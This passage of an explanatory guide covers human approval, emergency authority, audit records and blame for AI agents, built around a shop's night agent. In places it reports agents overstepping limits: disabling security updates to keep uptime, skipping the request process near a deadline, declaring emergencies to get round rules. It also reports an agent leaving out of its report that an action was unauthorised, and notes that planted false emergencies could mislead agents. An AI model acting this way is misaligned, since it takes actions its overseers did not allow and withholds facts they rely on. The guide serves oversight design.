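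Five minutes was a poor limit partly because reply times varied so much. Users took about five minutes on average to answer at their desks, an hour on a handheld device, and two days to decide whether to give a presentation. If a reply is equally likely in every minute, the chance of getting one within five minutes is 63% at a desk, 8% on a handheld device, and about 0.2% for a presentation. The agent was therefore almost certain to decide about presentations itself.

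The researchers replaced the fixed limit with what they call a transfer-of-control strategy, a planned sequence of steps. For example, Friday might ask the user, delay the meeting by 15 minutes, ask again and then decide. To compare strategies, the model uses four things:

- how good a decision the user or the agent is likely to make
- how likely a reply is at each moment
- how much waiting costs the group
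- how much time a delay would gain, and at what price

Delaying a meeting is a holding action. In the example that Scerri and colleagues work through, it is most valuable when the chance of a reply is moderate, because the agent doesn't need the extra time if the user is about to answer and wastes it if the user won't answer. At the shop, another ten minutes at 02:55 would probably achieve little, but stopping the orders until staff arrive in the morning delays the decision until somebody is certain to be there to make it.

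After the change, the agents never repeated those serious mistakes. Friday chose one long delay over many short ones, and it asked before cancelling anything important. Some users started arriving a minute or two early in case their agent decided they were late and postponed the meeting. The results come from a small group that included the system's designers, and a wrongly cancelled meeting is much easier to fix than a deleted archive.

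Users could also forbid particular actions, such as moving a meeting to lunchtime. The program ranked these prohibitions above any expected benefit. It also ruled out earlier steps that might lead to a forbidden result, if another course was open. The shop's agent should likewise rule out the deletion before it compares its other options.

Mirsky and colleagues recommend applying this work to today's agents and extending it to cover whether an action is reversible and what permissions the agent has. They also say that a more autonomous agent should still respect the limits its user has chosen.

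### When to stop waiting

The model of Scerri and colleagues can be used to calculate a time limit. Suppose an agent asks a person and will take a fallback action if no answer arrives by time *T*. Let *H* be the value of the person's decision, *F* the value of the fallback, and *C*(*t*) the total cost of waiting until time *t*. Replies arrive at a constant rate λ, so a mean reply time of 20 minutes gives λ = 1/20 per minute. Reply times then follow an exponential distribution, and the expected result is

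*V*(*T*) = ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>*T*</sup> λe<sup>−λ*t*</sup> [*H* − *C*(*t*)] d*t* + e<sup>−λ*T*</sup> [*F* − *C*(*T*)]

The integral covers the cases in which the person answers in time. The last term covers the rest, which have probability e<sup>−λ*T*</sup>. To find the best limit, differentiate with respect to *T*:

*V*′(*T*) = e<sup>−λ*T*</sup> [λ(*H* − *F*) − *C*′(*T*)]

The first factor is always positive, so waiting longer improves the result as long as

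λ(*H* − *F*) > *C*′(*T*)

The agent should wait while the reply rate times the gain from a human decision exceeds the current loss per minute from waiting. Losses already incurred don't affect the decision, because the agent can't recover them by acting now.

Suppose the mean reply time is 20 minutes, a human decision is worth 100 more than the fallback, and waiting *t* minutes causes a total loss of 0.1*t*². Each further minute brings about a 1 in 20 chance of gaining 100, which is worth 5. At time *t*, the loss grows by 0.2*t* per minute, which reaches 5 at 25 minutes. The agent should therefore stop waiting after 25 minutes. The chance of an answer arriving by then is 71%.

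| Time limit | Average benefit compared with taking the fallback at once |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 20 |
| 25 minutes | 43 |
| 60 minutes | 31 |
| None | 20 |

In this example, a five-minute limit is no better than waiting indefinitely.

The best limit on waiting depends heavily on how the loss from waiting grows. With an expected gain of 5 per minute, the agent should never stop waiting if the loss is a steady 3 per minute, and should not wait at all if it is a steady 6. At the shop, the loss is close to zero until 02:55 and then rises sharply, so the agent should wait until 02:55 for any plausible reply rate.

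A constant reply rate is a doubtful assumption at night, because the longer the manager doesn't answer, the more likely it is that her phone is off. Suppose there is a 30% chance from the start that she can't be reached at all, and the other figures stay the same. After 20 minutes of silence, the chance that she is reachable has fallen from 70% to about 46%, and the value of waiting another minute from 3.50 to about 2.30. The best limit on waiting is then between 13 and 14 minutes instead of 25.

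The agent's fallback can also be to ask the deputy. If the deputy would decide as well as the manager, waiting for the manager gains almost nothing, and the agent should ask the deputy almost immediately. The shop's ten-minute delay makes sense only if the manager usually decides better, or if the shop wants to avoid waking two people.

This formula, like the rule for when to ask, does not authorise any action. It would return a time limit even for deleting the archive if somebody entered the value of doing so as *F*.

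### Emergency access to hospital records

Hospitals have long let people act first and explain later. Access to a patient's record usually depends on a staff member's job and department, but a doctor may urgently need the record of a patient from another ward. Many record systems therefore let her override the block if she gives a reason, and they log the override so that someone can check it afterwards.

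Røstad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, examined the access logs of a hospital that relied heavily on overrides. They found that staff used overrides too often and too widely for them to count as exceptions.

Overrides can become routine without any bad intent. When the normal rules don't match how people work, staff can override them in seconds, while a request to change them may take weeks. Staff use the override again the next day and soon select the same reason from the menu without thinking. The managers who could correct the rules have little reason to act, since work continues.

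Frequent overrides also make misuse harder to find. Røstad and Edsberg concluded that nobody could realistically audit the log for misuse, because it was huge and many of the reasons in it were standard or uninformative. *Access Control in Heterogenous Health Care Systems*, a study from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, also found through a simulation that a large hospital could not check every override, and that checking even a few percent would be a very large job. For example, if staff made 5,000 overrides a day and each check took three minutes, checking them all would take 250 hours. Checking 2% would still take five hours, and a snooping employee's override would have only a 1 in 50 chance of being checked.

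The logs were still useful for improving the rules. Where staff had given informative reasons, Røstad and Edsberg could start to work out how to meet the same needs without an override. A company can use its agents' logs in the same way. If the shop's agent has to stop orders every month, the shop should buy a bigger disk. If the agent keeps asking for access to a harmless folder, someone authorised to do so should add the folder to its standing delegation.

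Later review can stop an ongoing action, correct a record or compensate a customer, but it can't make an employee forget a neighbour's diagnosis or restore a deleted archive. Review also deters people more than it deters software. Fear of losing her job may stop a nurse from opening a record out of curiosity. An agent has no job to lose, so reviewing its actions protects the shop only if somebody then changes its instructions, its permissions or the model.

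### Three legal patterns

The law also lets people act before they have approval, but the conditions vary widely. Under the US aviation rule 14 CFR 91.3, the pilot in command has final authority over the aircraft's operation. In an in-flight emergency that requires immediate action, the pilot may depart from any of the general flight rules in the same part of the regulations, but only as far as the emergency requires. The pilot must send the Federal Aviation Administration a written report if it requests one.

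The pilot's emergency power is very broad because nobody on the ground can fly the plane, and it goes to someone who has a licence, has trained for emergencies and will share the consequences. An AI agent meets none of these conditions, though it can perhaps act faster than anyone else. The shop should copy the limit on the pilot's power, which allows the pilot to depart from the rules only as far as the emergency requires. If the agent can solve the problem by stopping new orders, it has no reason to shut down the whole website.

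Article 5(3) of the EU's AI Act applies only to police use of live facial recognition and similar systems in public places. The Act permits this use for only a few purposes, such as finding a kidnapped person, and police normally need authorisation from a judge or an independent authority first. In a justified emergency they may start without it, but they must request it without undue delay and within 24 hours. If the authority refuses, they must stop immediately and delete the data and the results.

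In an urgent case, the police may ask for approval later, but they may use the system only for the same purposes as usual. They must make the request within 24 hours, though the decision may come after that. A company can adopt the same pattern for holding actions. The shop's agent could stop the orders at 02:55 and immediately ask the manager to confirm. If she refuses, staff would turn ordering back on. The pattern works less well when the first step has lasting effects. For example, if the police have already arrested someone by mistake, deleting the images doesn't help that person.

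Under the old English doctrine of agency of necessity, a ship's captain could sell a rotting cargo without the owner's permission if he had no practical way to contact the owner, the sale was necessary, and he acted reasonably and in good faith for the owner's benefit. In *Springer v Great Western Railway* (1921), a railway company had to pay damages for selling tomatoes that were spoiling during a strike, because it could have contacted the owner first. By the same reasoning, a single text message at 02:10 would not be enough if the shop's agent could also have phoned the manager and her deputy.

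An owner may also approve an unauthorised act afterwards, which lawyers call ratification. The law then generally treats the act as if the owner had authorised it from the start, if the owner knew the important facts. But the owner may refuse, so nobody has a right to act just because they expect ratification. If the agent deletes the archive and the finance director accepts the deletion the next day, she may settle the matter inside the company, but she can't bring back the records or excuse the shop from a legal duty to keep them.

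Neither doctrine gives software any authority. Blycha and colleagues point out that an AI agent is not an agent in law. The shop can borrow the doctrines' conditions, but a person with the right to do so has to write them into the delegation record before the emergency.

### The dispute over emergency authority

The argument for emergency authority is that delay can do more harm than a well-chosen action, as it did at Knight Capital. An agent that must always wait for a person is also easy to disable, since an attacker only has to keep the approver busy.

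The argument against an emergency clause is that an agent may find emergencies too easily, because declaring one gets it around rules that block its goal. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a related problem, in which an agent told to maximise uptime disables security updates to avoid restarts. An emergency clause would make this problem worse if the agent could declare an emergency whenever a restart threatened its target. Vuppala's test assistant, which skipped the request process when a deadline was near, is a small piece of evidence for this argument. An attacker could also plant a false emergency in an e-mail that the agent reads.

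False alarms matter a great deal because real emergencies are rare. Suppose the shop has a real emergency on one night in 1,000, and the agent always recognises it but also wrongly declares one on 1% of the other nights. Over 1,000 nights, the agent will declare about 11 emergencies, 10 of them false. If it stops the orders each time, at a cost of $900, the total is about $9,900, which is worth paying if the real emergency would have cost more. If it deleted an archive each time instead, the shop would lose about ten archives unnecessarily.

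The calculation supports emergency authority for cheap, reversible actions and is a strong argument against it for deletion. Cutting the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would leave about one false emergency for each real one and reduce the total cost to about $1,800.

The most useful safeguard is to let a measurement the agent doesn't control determine whether there is an emergency. The shop's clause depends on the disk monitor, so the agent can't invoke it by describing a situation as urgent. But a fixed trigger covers only the emergencies somebody foresaw, and an agent may be able to cause one of those. If it can write files to the database's disk, it can fill the disk itself, so the shop should store the agent's files elsewhere.

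The approval system, not the agent, should also establish that nobody has answered. In the design Blycha and colleagues propose, an agent can't suppress or bypass an escalation. The approval system should try at least two channels, such as a message and a phone call, and record whether each one got through. If the approval system is down, it can't confirm anything. The ordering system could then have its own rule to stop new orders when the disk is almost full, which would work without the agent or an approver.

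Agents may learn to be more careful in emergencies, but they should not be able to extend their own powers. Blycha and colleagues suggest that software trained on a person's past decisions may refuse actions, narrow the agent's authority or ask for further approval. If the person consistently approves a certain kind of action, the software may propose a wider rule, but the person has to approve it, so the agent cannot turn past emergencies into a general permission on its own. Software that learns to refuse too much can block a necessary holding action, so the organisation also has to limit how far the software may narrow the agent's authority.

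A second safeguard, like a second reviewer, adds little if it relies on the same facts as the first. For example, if the disk monitor reports the wrong figure, it will mislead both the agent and the ordering system. The shop could compare the monitor's figure with the size of the database files, measured separately.

A holding action also needs a planned end. If the agent turned ordering back on automatically after an hour, the database might fill up immediately, so the shop's clause leaves that decision to a member of staff. The approval system should keep calling the manager and the deputy until one of them takes over. Otherwise, the shop could stay closed long after the hosting company had enlarged the disk.

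The shop should limit how often the agent can use the clause. After three uses in three months, the clause could lapse until the person who granted it has reviewed the causes and renewed it. The agent might then be unable to act in a genuine emergency, so the shop should start that review after the second use.

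## Records and responsibility after the decision

Once the approver has answered, the shop needs a record that lets someone who wasn't there, such as a manager the next morning or a tribunal a year later, work out what happened. The agent's own account isn't enough. The agent at the Cincinnati laboratory, for example, reported a failed installation without mentioning that nobody had authorised it.

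### What the record has to show

The record should contain the request as the approver saw it, her name and the source of her authority, her answer and when she gave it, the action that followed, and any difference between what she approved and what happened. The approval system can supply the request and the answer. The system that carried out the action should report what it did, because comparing the approval with the action proves little if the agent supplied the account of both.

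The duty manager, Joan Petrie, approved the stop on orders at 02:20. Stopping orders would cost the shop about $900, so she asked whether the agent could delete the archive instead. The finance director, Helen Marsh, refused. The deletion needed both her approval and the compliance officer's, so her refusal ended the request before he had answered. The agent waited until 02:55 and then stopped the orders.

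| Item | Deleting the archive | Stopping new orders |
|---|---|---|
| Request as displayed | "Delete the archive of orders up to 2019. Nobody can restore it." Displayed at 02:33 | "Turn off new orders once, until a member of staff turns them on again. Customers who are already paying can finish." Displayed at 02:15 |
| Approver | Helen Marsh, finance director | Joan Petrie, duty manager |
| Source of authority | Register: she and the compliance officer decide on exceptions to the retention policy | Register: the duty manager decides alone. Rota: Petrie was on duty |
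| Answer and time | Refused at 02:41 | Approved at 02:20 |
| Action executed | None. The archive's hash was the same at 06:00 as at 02:33 | New orders off at 02:55. A member of staff turned them on at 06:00, after the hosting company had enlarged the disk |
| Difference | None | The command matched the approval, but the ordering system also cancelled two payments in progress |

The shop needs to record a refusal as fully as an approval. If the archive disappeared a week later, the shop would have to know that Marsh had refused and that the archive was still intact the morning after the refusal.

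A check that compared only the commands would have missed the cancelled payments. The right command ran, but its effect differed from the description Petrie had read. Someone should contact the two customers and correct the description before the agent uses it again.

If a manager ratifies an unauthorised action, her acceptance should be a new entry with its own timestamp. Nobody should edit the old entry to make it look as if she had approved the action beforehand.

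### How an approval loses its value as evidence

Salesforce has connected its chat service, Slack, to NVIDIA's OpenShell, which restricts what agents can reach. A colleague can now use a chat to approve an agent's request for more permissions. Blycha and colleagues think this may be adequate for a low-risk action inside one organisation, but probably not for a high-risk action or one that involves another company. The message and the permission it changed are in separate systems. As people edit or delete messages, or old ones expire, the evidence of what someone authorised can stop matching what the agent was able to do.

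Their November 2026 proposal, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), would keep the two together. It would register each agent to an identifiable person or organisation and check its actions against legal documents that software can read. For each check, AULA would record the agent's identity, the version of the clause applied, the result, the time and a hash of the data that the agent sent or received. The full data could stay with the parties, in an encrypted recording that they open only on agreed terms. The hash would show whether a recording produced later was the original.

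This protects confidential information, but a hash can't tell a reviewer what Petrie saw. The shop therefore has to keep the displayed text too.

Changes to the rules can also make an old decision look wrong. Suppose Marsh refused the deletion on 10 February, when the policy required the shop to keep orders for ten years. On 1 March the shop shortens the period to five years and backdates the change to 1 January. An auditor who reads only the new policy would conclude that Marsh had blocked a permitted deletion. Blycha and colleagues therefore want two dates in a legal record: the date on which the rule applied to the action, and the date that identifies which version of the rule was in force when someone checked it. With both dates, the auditor can see that Marsh correctly applied the policy as it stood at the time.

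AULA is still a proposal. Blycha and colleagues have not yet run the simulation meant to measure its effect, and they have left part of the technical specification for future work. The shop can get much of the benefit with a simpler log that accepts additions but no changes. Each entry would include a hash of the one before it, so altering an old entry would break the chain. Someone who controlled the whole log could recalculate every hash, so the shop should send the latest hash to an outside accountant each day.

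### Logging duties under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act requires less detail than the shop's record contains. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, high-risk AI systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system once it is in use.

Article 12 requires logs to name the people who check a result only if the system identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical features. Those logs must also record the period of each use, the reference database and the input that produced a match. A system that screens job applicants could therefore meet Article 12 without recording who approved a rejection.

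Article 26(6) of the EU AI Act requires an organisation that uses a high-risk system to keep the automatic logs under its control. As the law firm activeMind.legal explains, the organisation must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other EU or national law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise. IAPP, a professional body for privacy specialists, warns in *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* that companies with a general retention policy often can't prove that it covers their AI systems or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs.

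According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, the design duty will apply from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system, as will the Act's oversight duties. Article 26 applies from the same dates. The shop's night agent is probably not high-risk, so its owner has to choose how long to keep the records.

### Four kinds of responsibility

Mateescu argues in *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI* that delegation redistributes responsibility but does not remove it. People must be able to find out what an agent did and under which authority, and to interrupt or refuse what it does for them.

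Software makes it harder to see who is responsible. A company can question or discipline a colleague who signs off a change, but Dykstra points out that an agent's "approval" makes nobody responsible unless the organisation has arranged for someone to be. Authorship is also shared, since a change to a program may start with a person's request, pass through a model and automated tests, and reach customers after a reviewer has approved it.

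The shop should therefore separate responsibility for granting authority, designing the agent, approving the action and executing it. Suppose that the archive has disappeared. Who answers for it depends on what went wrong:

| What went wrong | Who answers for it |
|---|---|
| Akers's delegation record let the agent delete archives, though she had no right to allow this | Akers, for the grant |
| An engineer gave the agent a credential that could delete archives and left the retention policy out of its instructions | The engineer and whoever accepted the design |
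| Marsh and the compliance officer read an accurate request and unwisely approved it | Marsh and the compliance officer, for the approval |
| The storage system ran the deletion without checking for an approval | Whoever is in charge of the storage system, for the execution |

Several of these faults can occur together, and one person's mistake doesn't excuse another's. The agent issued the command in every case, but it can't compensate a customer or answer to an employer, so responsibility for execution has to rest with a person or a company.

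### Air Canada and its chatbot

A customer who has lost money doesn't need to know which employee was at fault. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, concerned Jake Moffatt, who booked flights after a grandmother's death. The chatbot on Air Canada's website told Moffatt that passengers who had already travelled could claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but its answer linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt applied within the 90 days and the airline refused, though an employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

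Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected it. The tribunal found that the chatbot was part of the website, that the airline was responsible for everything on it, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another.

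The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation, meaning that the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care and carelessly gave inaccurate information, and that Moffatt lost money by reasonably relying on it. The tribunal awarded C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees, for a total of C$812.02.

Business Law Today notes that this was not a court decision. Air Canada argued its case poorly, relying on contract terms it never supplied. The chatbot gave information but took no action, so the decision doesn't settle when an agent's unauthorised purchase binds its owner. It is still useful evidence that an organisation may have to answer for an automated statement that contradicts its own policy. The Civil Resolution Tribunal reached that result without asking which employee had written or approved the chatbot's answer. So although naming an approver helps a company find and correct its mistakes,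 it may not reduce what the company owes a customer.

Moffatt had kept a screenshot. The conversation took place in November 2022 and the decision came 15 months later, so a company that deleted its logs after six months would have had no record of the conversation. The shop should keep its approval records for as long as a customer could bring a claim, if data protection law allows it.

### When the nearest person takes the blame

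Elish (2019) warns in *Moral Crumple Zones* that people may blame the nearest human for the failure of a system that the human barely controlled. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and its designers.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators relied on a reading from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, though managers had ignored weeks of trouble with the pipe where the accident began.

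In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors on Air France Flight 447, and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly the plane. They failed to recover from a stall, and all 228 people on board died. Much of the American coverage focused on the pilots, although the controls didn't let either pilot feel what the other was doing, and Airbus had already begun replacing that type of sensor on other aircraft.

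Elish doesn't deny that the operators and pilots made serious mistakes, but she objects to the blame stopping with them. She also describes the case of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, where the blame went to the manufacturer's software instead. The operators had no way to see the fault, and investigators had months to find it before the accidents became widely known.

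Elish chose famous accidents, which don't show how often this happens, and she writes about public perceptions of blame rather than legal liability. Her argument still applies closely to approval systems. Blycha and colleagues concede that AULA can't stop someone from approving a request without thinking. It can only record the approval against that person's name, which they compare to how the law treats anyone who signs a document. If a company sends Petrie 50 requests a night and she approves a bad one without thinking, such a record would make her easy to blame but wouldn't name the person who decided to send her 50.

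### What makes blame fair

The record should name the approver, because otherwise nobody can explain the decision afterwards. It should also name whoever granted the approver's authority, set their workload and designed the agent. IAPP argues that an organisation chart doesn't prove that anyone oversees an AI system. A company needs evidence of who reviews its decisions, what that person may decide, when they must step in and who they can pass a problem to.

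It is fair to blame a named approver for a bad decision only if she had four things:

- **Information.** The request was accurate, and she could check the important facts without relying on the agent.
- **Time.** She could read the request and check those facts before the deadline, given everything else she had to do.
- **Competence.** She had the training to understand the action and its likely effects.
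- **The power to refuse.** Her refusal would have stopped the action, and her employer would not have punished her for a reasonable one.

By this test, the operators at Three Mile Island lacked information. Elish adds that they lacked the authority to correct the fault. In her view, the pilots of Flight 447 had enough information, but their training and the aircraft's design had left them poorly prepared to use it.

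Petrie had a clear request, a link to the disk monitor and 40 minutes before the deadline. She can fairly be held responsible for the lost sales, which were described in the request, but not for the two cancelled payments, because according to the request those customers could finish paying. Whoever wrote that description should explain the mistake.

### Whether blame makes approvers refuse or stall

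Personal blame may also change what approvers decide. This is an inference from their incentives, since Elish offers no evidence on it and Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands didn't vary what the testers stood to lose.

Suppose an action gains the company *G* if it goes well and loses *L* if it goes badly, and the chance that it goes badly is *p*. The company benefits on average from an approval when

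(1 − *p*) × *G* > *p* × *L*, or equivalently *p* < *G* / (*G* + *L*)

With a gain of $900 and a loss of $5,000, the company should want the action approved whenever *p*, the probability of the loss, is below about 15%. But suppose the approver feels 10% of any loss as blame and 1% of any gain as credit. For her, the gain is worth $9 and the loss is $500, so she will approve only if *p* is below about 1.8%. She will refuse, or look for someone else to share the decision, in many cases where the company would want her to approve.

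If she felt 10% of both the gain and the loss, her threshold would match the company's. The problem in this example is the unequal treatment of the two kinds of mistake. If instead nobody traces bad approvals but colleagues complain about every refusal, she has a reason to approve too much.

The shop should review harmful refusals and missed deadlines as well as harmful approvals. It should judge each decision on the facts available at the time and discipline people only for recklessness or dishonesty. If managers use the record mainly to punish people, staff may start settling difficult cases by phone, which leaves no record. The shop can check whether disciplining someone affects later decisions by comparing refusal rates and reply times before and after.

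### Turning exceptions into policy

The record can also show that a rule should be changed. If Marsh keeps approving the same kind of refund and the results are good, the shop may be able to let the agent make those refunds under a standing delegation. The results matter more than the number of approvals, because a careless approver would approve just as many.

A rough statistical rule helps a reviewer decide when there is enough evidence. If the reviewer checks *n* similar and independent cases and finds nothing wrong, the true rate of bad cases is probably below 3/*n*, with about 95% confidence. Suppose Marsh has approved 30 refunds of between $100 and $150, and a careful check finds no fault. The rate of bad refunds is then probably below 10%, and the expected loss below $15 per refund. If answering each question takes $20 worth of her time, the shop can reasonably raise the agent's limit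 to $150.

An action that could lose $5,000 needs far more evidence. At the same cost per question, the rate of bad cases would have to be below 0.4%. Showing that would take about 750 cases with no bad ones, which is more than the shop will ever collect for a rare action.

Past cases may also be a poor guide once the rule changes, because dishonest customers may learn that the agent pays claims of $149 without asking. The new limit should therefore expire after a few months unless somebody renews it, and Marsh should continue to review a sample. Reviewing also keeps her in practice. Mateescu warns that people who delegate repeatedly may lose the ability to supervise what they have delegated.

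Repeated refusals can justify a ban that software enforces. Suppose the agent asks to delete an archive 50 times, and Marsh has a 2% chance of approving by mistake each time. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.98<sup>50</sup> ≈ 0.64

Removing the agent's credential for deleting archives is safer than relying on Marsh to refuse 50 times. Before the shop does this, someone should check that the refusals were sound, since a ban would also block any justified requests. The people who own the retention policy should still be able to lift the ban.

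Whoever has the right to set the rule should make the change. Akers can amend the agent's delegation record to raise the refund limit, but should get Marsh's agreement, because the change takes decisions away from her. Marsh shouldn't raise the limit alone, since an overworked approver has a reason to hand over cases that still need a person. Marsh and the compliance officer would decide together on a standing exception to the retention policy. The agent may propose a change but not make it. Blycha and colleagues note that if the rule is part of a contract with another company, that company must also consent.

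Someone who neither approved the requests nor benefits from a wider limit should check the evidence first. In a shop this small, that person may have to be the outside accountant. The new rule should state who made it and when it takes effect. The old version should stay on file so a reviewer can judge earlier decisions by the rule in force at the time.
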